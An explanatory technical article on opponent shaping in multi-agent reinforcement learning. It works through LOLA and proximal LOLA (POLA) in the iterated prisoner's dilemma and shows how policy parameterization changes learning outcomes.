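# Policy parameterization in opponent shaping, and proximal LOLA (POLA)

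## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the LOLA update

Opponent shaping is an approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn from rewards in a shared environment. An agent that shapes its opponent chooses its own updates partly for their effect on what the opponent will learn next. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed the first method to do this explicitly, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reported that LOLA's outcome depends on how a policy is represented by numerical parameters, and they proposed a revision called proximal LOLA, or POLA.

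A policy gives an agent's probability of each action in each state. Two agents can have the same policy but different parameters, and LOLA can then lead them to different behaviour. POLA measures the size of an update by how much the behaviour changes instead of how far the parameters move. The difference between LOLA and POLA is clearest in a small repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every return has an exact formula.

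### The game

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pot, the pot grows by a factor of f, and the players split it evenly, regardless of who contributed. Each player's payoff is therefore c·f/2, where c is the number of players who cooperated, minus 1 if that player cooperated.

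The number f is the cooperation factor. A contribution of 1 returns only f/2 to the player who made it, so when f is below 2, a player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two cooperators earn f − 1 each and two defectors earn 0, so both players do better by cooperating together than by defecting together when f exceeds 1. The game is therefore a dilemma for f between 1 and 2. At f = 4/3 the payoffs are as follows.

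| Moves in the round | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying every entry by 3 and subtracting 2 gives the table that Foerster and colleagues used: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the learning rate, and subtracting a constant does not change the ranking of policies. An average of 1/3 per round in the original table therefore corresponds to an average of −1 in theirs.

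When the prisoner's dilemma is played once, its only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In the iterated version, the players repeat the game, and a reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ represents the probability that the game continues after each round. Foerster and colleagues set it to 0.96, which gives an expected length of 25 rounds.

A player with one-step memory sees only the previous round, so there are five states: DD, DC, CD, CC and the start, which has no previous round. Here the agent's own move comes first, so DC means that the agent defected and the other player cooperated. When one player is in DC, the other is in CD. (Foerster and colleagues list agent 1's move first for both agents, so their agent 2 reciprocates by cooperating after CD. This makes the two papers' tables easy to misread when comparing them.) A policy is five probabilities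 of cooperating, one for each state.

The best-known policy is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. In the notation above, TFT cooperates in the start state, CC and DC, and defects in CD and DD. Against TFT, a selfish player does best to cooperate if it values future rewards enough. A player that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 − f/2 immediately but loses f/2 in the next round, when TFT retaliates. With discounting, the loss outweighs the gain when f is larger than 2/(1 + γ). Permanent defection is worse than cooperation under the same condition. At γ = 0.96 the threshold is about 1.02, so TFT can sustain cooperation in almost the whole range of f where the dilemma exists.

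Mutual TFT is thus an equilibrium of the iterated game, as is unconditional defection by both players. There are infinitely many other equilibria, so it matters which one a learning rule reaches.

One-step memory also makes the return of any pair of policies computable without playing a single round. Let p be agent 1's probability of cooperating in some state and q the other player's probability in the mirrored state. The next outcome is CC with probability pq, CD with p(1 − q), DC with (1 − p)q and DD with (1 − p)(1 − q). Those four numbers are one row of a 4 × 4 transition matrix P. With p₀ for the probabilities of the first round's outcomes and r₁ for agent 1's payoffs, the discounted return is

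V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r₁.

The loss L₁ is −V₁. At f = 4/3, two TFT players each earn 1/3 per round, two players who toss a coin in every state each earn 1/6 on average, and two unconditional defectors earn 0.

### Policies and their parameters

A learning algorithm changes a policy by adjusting stored numbers called parameters. A parameterization is the way those numbers determine the policy.

The simplest policy parameterization in Zhao and colleagues' experiments is a table θ of five numbers, one per state. The agent cooperates in state s with probability sigmoid(θ[s]), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each entry is a logit, the log-odds of cooperating, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, 2.2 to about 0.9 and −2.2 to about 0.1. Every policy whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 has exactly one such table.

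The alternative is a small neural network. Its input is six numbers, three for each player, which indicate whether that player last defected, last cooperated, or has not yet moved. A hidden layer combines them, and the network outputs a probability of cooperating. The paper's public code, Silent-Zebra's *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)*, uses a hidden size of 16 for the LOLA runs with networks.

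Such a network can express the same behaviour as the table, but changing one weight usually alters the agent's behaviour in several states at once, whereas changing one table entry alters it in only one. Two sets of parameters are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same action probabilities in every state, and many different settings of a network's weights are equivalent in this way. Foerster and colleagues had already noted that one can permute the weights of a fully connected layer without changing what the network computes.

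### Naive learning

A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other player as fixed. If agent 2 learns this way, each step is

θ₂ ← θ₂ − η ∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the step size. This learner remains a standard test opponent. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use the same step on the same kind of logit table, and they note that pairs of naive learners often end in mutual defection.

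When both tables start at zero, both players cooperate half the time in every state, so the other player's next move does not depend on what the agent does now. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1 − f/2, which is 1/3 at f = 4/3, and brings no later benefit. The gradient on each logit is minus this loss, times the discounted number of visits to the state, times the slope of the sigmoid, which is 1/4 at zero. With γ = 0.96, the rounds after the first have a total weight of 24, or 6 for each of the four states, so the gradient on each of those four logits is −1/3 × 6 × 1/4 = −0.5. The start state has a weight of 1, so its gradient is about −0.08. Both players drift towards defection in every state, and neither ever meets an opponent who rewards cooperation.

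Zhao and colleagues report that naive learning can find TFT if it starts close enough to it, but never from policies near random. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, list several gradient methods more sophisticated than naive learning that also converge to mutual defection from random starts.

### The LOLA update

LOLA agents anticipate the naive step. Agent 1 does not minimise L₁(θ₁, θ₂), its loss against the opponent as it stands, but

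L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

its loss against the opponent after one naive update. The opponent's step contains θ₁, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Agent 1 therefore differentiates through that step. One update goes like this:

1. Compute the opponent's anticipated parameters θ₂′ = θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂), and keep them as a function of θ₁.
2. Evaluate agent 1's loss at (θ₁, θ₂′).
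3. Take the gradient with respect to θ₁ along both routes, the direct one and the one through θ₂′.
4. Move θ₁ against that gradient with agent 1's own step size α, and discard θ₂′.

By the chain rule the gradient in the third step is

∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂′) − η (∇₁∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂))ᵀ ∇₂L₁(θ₁, θ₂′).

The first term reduces agent 1's own loss against the anticipated opponent. The second is the shaping term, in which ∇₁∇₂L₂ measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂L₁ measures how agent 1's loss changes with agent 2's parameters. Without this term, an agent would only predict the opponent's next policy and respond to it. Foerster and colleagues attribute the emergence of reciprocity to differentiating through the opponent's step.

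The original LOLA paper used a first-order expansion of this objective around the opponent's current parameters. Zhao and colleagues differentiate the objective directly, which in their experience gives better and more consistent results.

The coin-tossing start shows what shaping does. Suppose agent 2 considers cooperating in some state. It pays 1/3 at once, and one round later it receives 2/3, discounted by γ, for every unit by which its cooperation raised agent 1's chance of cooperating. Agent 1 controls that second quantity. If it raises its logits in CC and DC, the states that follow the opponent's cooperation, the opponent's gradient tilts towards cooperating. Higher logits in CD and DD tilt it the other way. Working the terms out at f = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, with the original paper's expansion, gives these pulls on agent 1's logits (a positive number means more cooperation):

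| State | Pull from own return | Pull from shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DD | −0.50 | −0.48 η |
| DC | −0.50 | +0.48 η |
| CD | −0.50 | −0.48 η |
| CC | −0.50 | +0.48 η |
| Start | −0.08 | 0 |

If η is small, self-interest outweighs shaping and LOLA learns to defect like a naive learner, only a little faster in some states than in others. Just above η = 1, the signs of the update in DC and CC flip, and the update points towards cooperating exactly when the other player has just cooperated. Silent-Zebra's settings for LOLA with tables are η = 3 and α = 25, so η is well above this threshold. The direct form changes the sizes of the updates but, at η = 3, none of their signs. This agrees with the runs of Zhao and colleagues, in which LOLA with a large enough η always moved a table of logits from a near-random policy towards reciprocity. Shaping does not at first encourage cooperation in the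 start state, but once the other player reciprocates, opening with cooperation is in a player's own interest even without shaping.

The arithmetic leaned on the table at every step. Each pull acts on the logit of one state and on no other.

### What agents with tables learn

Zhao and colleagues averaged the learned probabilities of cooperating over 20 runs and both agents. The averages at f = 1.33 are below, with TFT for comparison.

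| | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive learners | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LOLA's row is the same at all five reported values of f, from 1.1 to 1.6. The results use the best step sizes found, so they show what tabular LOLA can do after tuning. The naive learners' 0.19 in CC is probably left over from earlier in training, because players who almost always defect rarely visit that state and the gradient there fades.

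The original results were a little less clear-cut. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues reported a probability of tit-for-tat play of 81.0% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for pairs of naive learners, with average rewards per round of −1.06 and −1.98 on their scale. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average reward would have been nearer −1.8 than −1.98, so the 20.8% should not be read as the share of pairs that cooperated.

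*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* also tests LOLA agents against naive learners. Against a naive opponent, a LOLA agent earned −1.28, while a naive learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA opponent, a LOLA agent earned −1.04, while a naive learner earned −1.54. LOLA therefore earned more against either opponent. This comparison covers only two learning rules in one game, and the paper does not claim to prove anything more general.

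LOLA has two weaknesses unrelated to the use of tabular policies. Agent 1 needs the opponent's parameters and payoffs to compute the opponent's anticipated step. It also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Willi and colleagues set out to remove this inconsistency. LOLA reached TFT in the experiments above despite both problems.

But those experiments had five states, and a table needs one entry per state. A player who remembers the whole history of play, or who sees a grid with moving objects, needs a neural network. Zhao and colleagues kept the game and the LOLA rule, replaced the table with a network, and often got unconditional defection. The network can represent TFT, so the question is what changes in the LOLA update when a network replaces the table.

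## Why equivalent policies learn differently under LOLA

Gradient learning depends on parameterization even when only one player is learning. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, cooperates with probability p = 0.5, and earns a return equal to p. The agent takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

If the agent stores its policy as p = sigmoid(θ), then θ starts at 0, where the slope of the sigmoid is 1/4. The step moves θ to 0.25 and p to 0.562. If the agent stores the same policy as p = sigmoid(3φ), then φ starts at 0, but the slope of p with respect to φ is 3/4. The step moves φ to 0.75, the logit to 2.25 and p to 0.905. The logit moves 9 times as far because the factor of 3 multiplies the gradient and then multiplies φ to give the logit.

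In this example a learning rate of 1/9 would cancel the difference. With several states, a single learning rate is usually not enough.

### From parameters to logits

Let x be the vector of an agent's five logits, in the order DD, DC, CD, CC, start. Suppose the agent stores a vector θ and computes x = Qθ, where Q is an invertible matrix. If Q is the identity, this is the plain table. Any other invertible Q gives a pre-conditioned parameterization, which can express the same policies.

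Let g be the gradient of the agent's return with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is Qᵀg, so a step of size α changes θ by αQᵀg. Multiplying by Q gives the change in the logits:

Δx = α QQᵀg.

With the plain table, QQᵀ is the identity, and each logit follows its own gradient. If Q is diagonal, each logit still follows only its own gradient, but the logits move at different speeds. If QQᵀ has nonzero entries off the diagonal, the gradient in one state also moves the logits in other states.

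Zhao and colleagues used a matrix of this last kind for agent 1. Their Q₁ is the identity except for the CD column, which has −2 in the other four rows. The logit in CD is then θ[CD], and the logit in every other state s is θ[s] − 2θ[CD]. Agent 2's matrix has its −2s in the column of the mirrored state, DC, so the two matrices are the same if each agent lists its own move first.

The table below shows how Q₁ affects a gradient step with α = 1 in two examples. The examples are illustrative and are not from the paper.

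| | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient towards defection everywhere | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Resulting change in logits | −15 | −15 | +7 | −15 | −15 |
| Gradient towards tit-for-tat | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Resulting change in logits | +9 | +11 | −5 | +11 | +11 |

In the first example, raising θ[CD] by one unit lowers four other logits by 2 each, which contributes +8 to the gradient, and raises the CD logit by 1, which contributes −1. The gradient on θ[CD] is therefore +7, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after CD, although defecting there would give it a higher return.

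In the second example the gradient on θ[CD] is −5, which raises every other logit by 10. The sign at DD flips, so the agent moves towards cooperating after mutual defection. If training continued in that direction until the agent defected only in CD, the agent would cooperate every second round against an opponent who always defects. At f = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, this opponent's return would be 8.50, compared with 8.33 for mutual cooperation, so cooperation is not the best reply to this policy as it is to tit-for-tat.

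### Why a network couples the states

A neural network computes its logits from its weights by a nonlinear function. The Jacobian J of that function has a row for each state and a column for each weight, and each entry is the slope of one logit with respect to one weight. The gradient on the weights is Jᵀg, and a small change in the weights changes the logits by J times that change. To first order, then,

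Δx = α JJᵀg.

The entry of JJᵀ for two states is the dot product of their rows in J. It is large when the same weights affect the logits of both states.

The coupling is easy to see in a network with no hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the six inputs that Zhao and colleagues use. Two inputs are active in each state, one for the agent's last move and one for the other player's. The entry of JJᵀ for two states is the number of active inputs they share. It is 2 for a state with itself, 0 for CC with DD, and 1 for CC with CD, which share the agent's own cooperation. The start state shares no active inputs with the others. A gradient that pushes only the CC logit therefore moves the CD and DC logits in the same direction, half as far as the CC logit.

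This small network multiplies a push by 4 if it is equal in DD, DC, CD and CC, but by only 2 if it is towards reciprocity (up in DC and CC, down in DD and CD). A push towards cooperating only when the two players' last moves matched is multiplied by 0, so the network cannot learn that policy. A hidden layer removes this restriction, but J then depends on the current weights and changes during training.

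J can also differ between two networks that behave identically. Suppose a signal passes through a hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, and the unit passes positive signals on unchanged. Only the product vw affects the output, but the unit's contribution to JJᵀ is proportional to v² + w². That sum is 2 when both weights are 1, and about 100 when one is 10 and the other is 0.1. The two settings give the same policy, but a gradient step moves the logit about 50 times as far in the second.

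Not every difference in weights has this effect. Reordering the hidden units, the example Foerster and colleagues gave, only reorders the columns of J. This leaves JJᵀ unchanged, so the gradient step changes the policy's behaviour in the same way.

### Two matrices in the LOLA update

LOLA involves the parameters of both players, so two such matrices enter the update. Let M₁ = Q₁Q₁ᵀ for agent 1 and M₂ = Q₂Q₂ᵀ for the opponent, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ now be gradients with respect to the players' logits. The opponent's anticipated step changes its logits by −ηM₂∇₂L₂. Agent 1 therefore minimises

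L₁(x₁, x₂ − ηM₂∇₂L₂(x₁, x₂)).

Differentiating with respect to x₁ gives the expression in brackets below, and agent 1's own parameterization then multiplies it by M₁:

Δx₁ = −α M₁ [∇₁L₁ − η (∇₁∇₂L₂)ᵀ M₂ ∇₂L₁].

For transformed tables, the formula is exact if we evaluate the two gradients of L₁ at the opponent's anticipated logits. For networks, it holds to first order, with J₁J₁ᵀ and J₂J₂ᵀ in place of the two matrices. For plain tables, both matrices are the identity, and the formula is the LOLA update from the previous section.

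In expanding this objective, the original paper dropped the term that describes how agent 1's own gradient changes when the opponent moves. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) restored it in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. The restored term contains the opponent's step, and hence M₂, so both versions depend on the parameterization.

Changing M₂ alone can reverse what LOLA learns. From the coin-tossing start at f = 4/3 with η = 3, LOLA with plain tables moves towards cooperation in DC and CC. If the opponent's table instead stores twice each logit, and each entry is halved before use, the opponent's behaviour is the same, but M₂ is a quarter of the identity. η = 3 then has the effect of η = 0.75, which is below the threshold of about 1 above which shaping outweighs self-interest. The pull in DC and CC becomes −0.50 + 0.48 × 0.75 = −0.14, and agent 1 moves towards defection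 in every state.

For the network without a hidden layer, the two matrices have opposite effects on the threshold for η. If only agent 1 uses this network, it multiplies uniform pushes more strongly, which raises the threshold from about 1 to about 2. If only the opponent uses it, the shaping term becomes 4 times as large and the threshold falls to about a quarter. A network's effect therefore depends on the two matrices and the step sizes, and it does not always tilt LOLA towards defection.

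Zhao and colleagues believe that the agent's own update is more sensitive to parameterization than the opponent's simulated step. They argue that the opponent's step usually points towards defection in every state, whereas the agent's own update needs second-order gradients and has to find reciprocity. That seems plausible as a tendency, but the halved table shows that the opponent's step alone can change the result.

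### One LOLA update from the same policy

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the sensitivity with neural networks. They took two networks with the same architecture but different weights, chosen so that both produced the same policy in the prisoner's dilemma with one-step memory at f = 1.33. After one LOLA update to each, with the same hyperparameters, the two networks had very different probabilities of cooperating in DD, DC, CD and CC.

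Because the starting policy, the game and the step sizes were all the same, only the weights can explain the difference. This comparison used one pair of networks and one update, so it shows that the weights matter, but not how often they change the final outcome of training.

In Zhao and colleagues' runs on the transformed tables with Q₁ and Q₂ at f = 1.33, the average probability of cooperating after LOLA training was 0.96 in CD and 0.00 in DD, DC, CC and the start state. This pattern matches the signs in the first example in the table above. Two such players defect in the first round and stay in DD. They almost never reach CD, so they behave as unconditional defectors despite the 0.96.

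The first update from the coin-tossing start shows one way this can happen. Suppose both agents use the transformed tables and keep η = 3, which works well for plain tables.

1. With plain tables, the opponent's anticipated step lowers four of its logits by 1.5 and the start logit by 0.25. It would still cooperate with a probability of about 0.18 in the four states and 0.44 at the start.
2. With the transformed tables, the same step lowers the logits in DD, DC and CC by 17.5 and the start logit by 16.25, and raises the CD logit by 8. The probability of cooperating in DD, DC and CC falls to about 1 in 40 million.
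3. At such extreme logits the sigmoid is almost flat. Small changes in the opponent's logits no longer affect agent 1's loss, so ∇₂L₁ is practically zero and the shaping term vanishes.
4. Agent 1 is left with its own gradient against an opponent who always defects, which is (−1, 0, −1, 0, −0.08) in the usual order of states. M₁ turns this into a change in logits proportional to (−3.3, −2.3, +1.2, −2.3, −2.4).

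The result has the same pattern as the trained policies, but it does not reconstruct the runs, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the step sizes for each parameterization and may have used a smaller η. A smaller η would shorten the opponent's step, but α and η are scalars, so they cannot undo a matrix that mixes states. No setting they tried made LOLA find tit-for-tat with these tables.

### Why the outcome can change as well as the speed

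With one learner, an awkward parameterization usually only slows learning. A small step changes the return by αgᵀMg, which is positive for any invertible Q unless the gradient is zero. The learner therefore keeps improving and stops only where a learner with a plain table would stop, though it may end at a different local optimum if there are several.

Two learners have no such guarantee, because each player's return also depends on the other's step. If both are naive learners, agent 1's loss changes by approximately

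−α[(∇₁L₁)ᵀM₁∇₁L₁ + (∇₂L₁)ᵀM₂∇₂L₂].

The first product is never negative, but the second can have either sign, and its size depends on how the opponent parameterizes its policy. With tabular policies that start at 50/50, agent 1's own step adds about 1.0α to its return and the opponent's step subtracts about 2.0α, so both players end up worse off by following their own gradients. Letcher and colleagues point out that the players' combined gradient is in general not the gradient of any single function. There is no common quantity that every step improves, whatever the parameterization.

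The iterated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria. Changing the direction of the early steps changes what each player's opponent does, which changes the next gradient, and so on. The two parameterizations can therefore lead to different equilibria instead of reaching the same one at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues claim this for LOLA, and their runs with transformed tables support it.

M₁ multiplies the whole bracket in the LOLA update, so an invertible M₁ changes the learning path but not the points where the update is zero. M₂ is inside the bracket and can move those points.

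A small game from Letcher and colleagues makes this concrete. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push with forces x and y. The bicycle moves smoothly when the forces cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

In the tandem game, naive learners stop updating wherever x + y = 1. Letcher and colleagues showed that LOLA does not preserve these fixed points. Each rider pushes harder, expecting the other to give way, and both end up with higher losses.

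How much higher depends on the parameterization. Let each rider's force be a constant times its stored parameter, and let m be the square of that constant, so that M₁ = M₂ = m. Setting the update of Letcher and colleagues to zero gives

x + y = (1 − 2ηm) / (1 − 4ηm).

With η = 0.05 and m = 1, the riders come to rest at x + y = 1.125. If each force is instead twice the stored parameter, m is 4 and they come to rest at x + y = 3. When the riders push equally hard, each one's loss is 0 at the naive resting point, 0.14 at the first LOLA point and 6 at the second. The game and η are identical in the two LOLA cases, and only the units of the parameters differ. (This extension to m is again an illustration and does not appear in their paper.)

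### Evidence from hidden games

A separate line of research studies hidden games, in which each player adjusts parameters, a fixed smooth map turns those parameters into a strategy, and only the strategies affect the payoffs. An iterated prisoner's dilemma between neural networks has the same form. The published results mostly cover naive gradient learners rather than LOLA, in zero-sum games or games with a similar convex structure, so they are evidence about the effect of the map without opponent shaping.

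*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) already contains the matrix JJᵀ in its simplest form. The paper studies two-player zero-sum games in which each player has two strategies, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player's probability of choosing the first strategy changes at a rate proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the map from the player's parameters to that probability. This squared length is JJᵀ for a single output.

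From most reasonable starting points, the players cycle around the equilibrium forever. The map does not fully explain this, since gradient learners also cycle in the plain version of the game. A second result is more relevant to parameterization. Flokas and colleagues constructed maps with local optima, where the squared gradient is zero and learning stops even if the player could gain by changing its strategy. For some of these maps, a set of starting points with positive probability leads to these false equilibria, which do not exist in the game between strategies.

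Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, tested removing the effect of the map from parameters to strategies. They multiplied each player's gradient by a matrix P, so the strategies move according to JPJᵀ instead of JJᵀ, where J is the map's Jacobian. For a suitable P, JPJᵀ is the identity. The method requires J to have full rank, meaning that a player can change its strategy in every direction by adjusting its parameters.

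One experiment used a version of the El Farol Bar game, in which 30 players each choose a probability of visiting a bar that may be crowded. Each player had five parameters, which a fixed neural network turned into that probability. Over 100 random starts, plain gradient descent failed to reach the equilibrium, while the corrected method converged to it quickly. The game, networks and step size were the same, so the difference comes from correcting for the map from parameters to probabilities. The effect was weaker in a version of matching pennies, where plain gradient descent was erratic and slower but did reach the equilibrium. These experiments show that the parameterization can determine whether players reach an equilibrium. Because each game has only one, they cannot show whether the parameterization also affects which equilibrium players reach when there are several.

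Some networks avoid the problem without a correction. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that gradient learners with two-layer networks converge to equilibrium in a class of hidden zero-sum games. The proof requires suitable random initial weights, players who update in turn, and a network whose width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. These conditions keep J from becoming nearly singular, which would break the guarantee. The result does not cover general-sum games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the network in the LOLA experiments, with 16 hidden units, is far narrower than those in the theorem.

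Sakos and colleagues use a correction related to the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the output instead of the parameters. Applying the same idea to LOLA would require two corrections. Correcting only agent 1's update would remove M₁, but M₂ would remain inside the shaping term, so the update would still depend on the opponent's parameterization.

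## How ideal POLA measures updates in policy space

Removing M₁ and M₂ from the LOLA update requires changing both the agent's own step and the opponent's simulated step. Zhao and colleagues treat each step as a trade-off between lowering a loss and staying close to the current point. Ideal POLA, the exact but usually intractable form of their method, measures closeness by comparing how the policies behave.

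### A gradient step as a compromise

The proximal operator is a standard way to write such a compromise. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, define it for a function f and a current point z as

prox(z) = arg min over x of [ f(x) + ‖x − z‖² / (2λ) ].

Here "arg min over x" is the x at which the expression in brackets is smallest. The second term grows with the distance from z, and a larger λ moves x further towards the minimum of f. If f is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, then under mild conditions exactly one point minimises the sum.

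Gradient descent is a special case. Replace f by its tangent at z, which is f(z) + ∇f(z)ᵀ(x − z), and set the derivative of the whole expression to zero. This gives ∇f(z) + (x − z)/λ = 0, or

x = z − λ∇f(z),

which is a gradient step with learning rate λ. With f itself instead of the tangent, the solution is x = z − λ∇f(x), so the step uses the slope at its destination. The difference matters for long steps. For f(x) = x²/2, z = 1 and λ = 3, the gradient step lands on −2, which is further from the minimum at 0 than the starting point. The proximal step lands on 0.25.

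Even with exact minimisation, a proximal step depends on the parameterization if its penalty measures distance between stored numbers. Suppose a learner stores a number θ and computes x = 3θ. By a rule that Parikh and Boyd give for scaled variables, its proximal step moves x as if λ were 3² = 9 times as large. This is the same factor as in the single-choice example, where an agent stored its logit divided by 3.

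### LOLA as one proximal step inside another

LOLA contains two gradient steps, and Zhao and colleagues rewrite each as a proximal step.

- For a fixed θ₁, the opponent's simulated step θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂) minimises the tangent to L₂ at θ₂, plus the squared distance from θ₂ divided by 2η.
- Let G(θ₁) be agent 1's loss after the opponent's simulated step. LOLA's update of θ₁ minimises the tangent to G at θ₁, plus the squared distance from θ₁ divided by 2α.

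The tangent to G includes the opponent's reaction, so it is not the first-order expansion used in the original LOLA paper.

Ideal POLA makes two changes at both levels. It uses the actual loss instead of the tangent, and it penalises differences between policies instead of distances between parameters. Writing π(θ) for the policy that the parameters θ produce, agent 1's new parameters are

θ₁′ = arg min over u of [ L₁(u, θ₂′(u)) + β_out D(π(θ₁) ‖ π(u)) ],

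where the opponent's simulated response to a candidate u is

θ₂′(u) = arg min over v of [ L₂(u, v) + β_in D(π(θ₂) ‖ π(v)) ].

The second problem must be solved again for every u that agent 1 considers, because the opponent's response depends on u. Agent 1 then picks the u that best balances a low loss after this response against a small change in its own policy. Restoring the tangents and the squared parameter distances reduces the equations to LOLA, which is how Zhao and colleagues prove that LOLA approximates POLA.

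D is a divergence, a number that is 0 when two policies are the same and positive when they differ. Zhao and colleagues use the KL divergence, averaged over states. For a choice between two actions with probability p before the update and q after it, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so a single update never makes a policy fully deterministic.

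The weights β_out and β_in act as inverse step sizes. With a squared-distance penalty, a weight of β corresponds to a learning rate of 1/(2β). A larger β_in makes the simulated opponent move less, which shrinks the shaping term. As β_in approaches 0, the simulated opponent moves all the way to its best response.

Letting the simulated opponent move very far may be undesirable. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports a related experiment in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with LOLA-DiCE, a version of LOLA originally built for sampled play. When the agent simulated many naive steps of the opponent, it learned to extort naive learners, getting them to cooperate on terms that favoured itself. Adding the agent's ordinary gradient back into the update improved the results. The experiment did not include POLA, but a very small β_in could plausibly have the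 same effect as simulating many naive steps.

In the single-choice example, the agent's return equals its probability q of cooperating. With the new penalty, weighted by 4, the agent minimises −q + 4 KL(0.5 ‖ q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q² + 3q − 2 = 0, so q = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616.

This calculation does not use the agent's parameters. An agent that stores the logit ends with a value of 0.247, and one that stores a third of the logit ends with 0.082, but both cooperate with probability 0.5616. With an ordinary gradient step and a learning rate of 1, the same two agents cooperated with probabilities 0.562 and 0.905.

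### The invariance theorem

Zhao and colleagues call an update rule invariant to policy parameterization if agent 1's policy after the update depends only on the two agents' policies before it, not on which parameters represent them. Agent 1's new parameters may still depend on that choice.

Their theorem is that ideal POLA has this property, provided that each arg min is unique. The proof has three steps:

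1. Fix a candidate u for agent 1, and let the opponent start from θ₂a or from θ₂b, which give the same policy. The loss L₂(u, v) does not depend on the starting point. The penalty depends on it only through π(θ₂a) or π(θ₂b), which are equal. The two problems are therefore identical and have the same solution.
2. This is true for every u, so the opponent's simulated response is the same function of u in both cases.
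3. Agent 1's problem then has the same first term in both cases. Its penalty depends on the starting point only through π(θ₁a) or π(θ₁b), which are also equal, so the solution is the same.

The first step of the same argument fails for LOLA, because the squared distances ‖v − θ₂a‖² and ‖v − θ₂b‖² can differ even when θ₂a and θ₂b give the same policy.

The theorem covers very little if its uniqueness condition is taken literally. In a table of logits, each policy has exactly one set of parameters, so θ₁a and θ₁b are equal and the theorem is trivial. In a neural network, reordering the hidden units of any solution gives another solution, so the arg min is almost never unique.

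A weaker condition is enough, namely that exactly one policy solves each problem. Every term in both problems depends on the parameters only through the policies, so agent 1's loss and penalty are the same whichever of that policy's many parameter settings the solver returns.

Even this weaker condition can fail, because returns in a game are generally not concave. Suppose a player makes two moves, cooperating each time with probability q, and earns 1 if the moves match and −1 if they differ. Its expected return is (2q − 1)². Starting from q = 0.5 with a penalty weight of 1, the proximal problem has two equally good solutions, q = 0.854 and q = 0.146. With a weight of 2 or more, the only solution is to stay at 0.5. A heavier penalty helps make the solution unique, but it also shortens the steps.

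Zhao and colleagues reply that non-uniqueness is not a problem in practice, because their algorithms approximate each arg min by several gradient steps. This guarantees that the algorithm returns something, but the steps act on parameters, so when there are several solutions, the parameterization can influence which one they reach. Stopping early has a similar effect, since the path to a solution depends on the parameterization even if the solution does not.

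The theorem also compares parameters only within one parameterization, but the argument extends to two different parameterizations if they can express the same policies. The plain table and the pre-conditioned table satisfy this condition. The network without a hidden layer does not, because its logits in CC and DD always have the same sum as its logits in CD and DC. If the solution for a table breaks that equality, the network cannot express it, so the network's solution is a different policy.

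Invariance does not fix LOLA's other faults. In the tandem game of Letcher and colleagues, LOLA's resting point depended on the units. Ideal POLA can be applied to the same game with D as the squared difference between forces and a penalty weight of 10, which corresponds to a step size of 0.05. The riders then come to rest at x + y = 1.11, whatever the units. They still push harder than naive learners, who stop at 1, but changing the units no longer makes this worse. Two other extensions of LOLA address different faults. SOS, by Letcher and colleagues, addresses the loss of resting points like that of the naive learners, and COLA, by Willi and colleagues, addresses the false assumption that the opponent is a naive learner. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither is invariant to parameterization.

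### Small steps and the natural gradient

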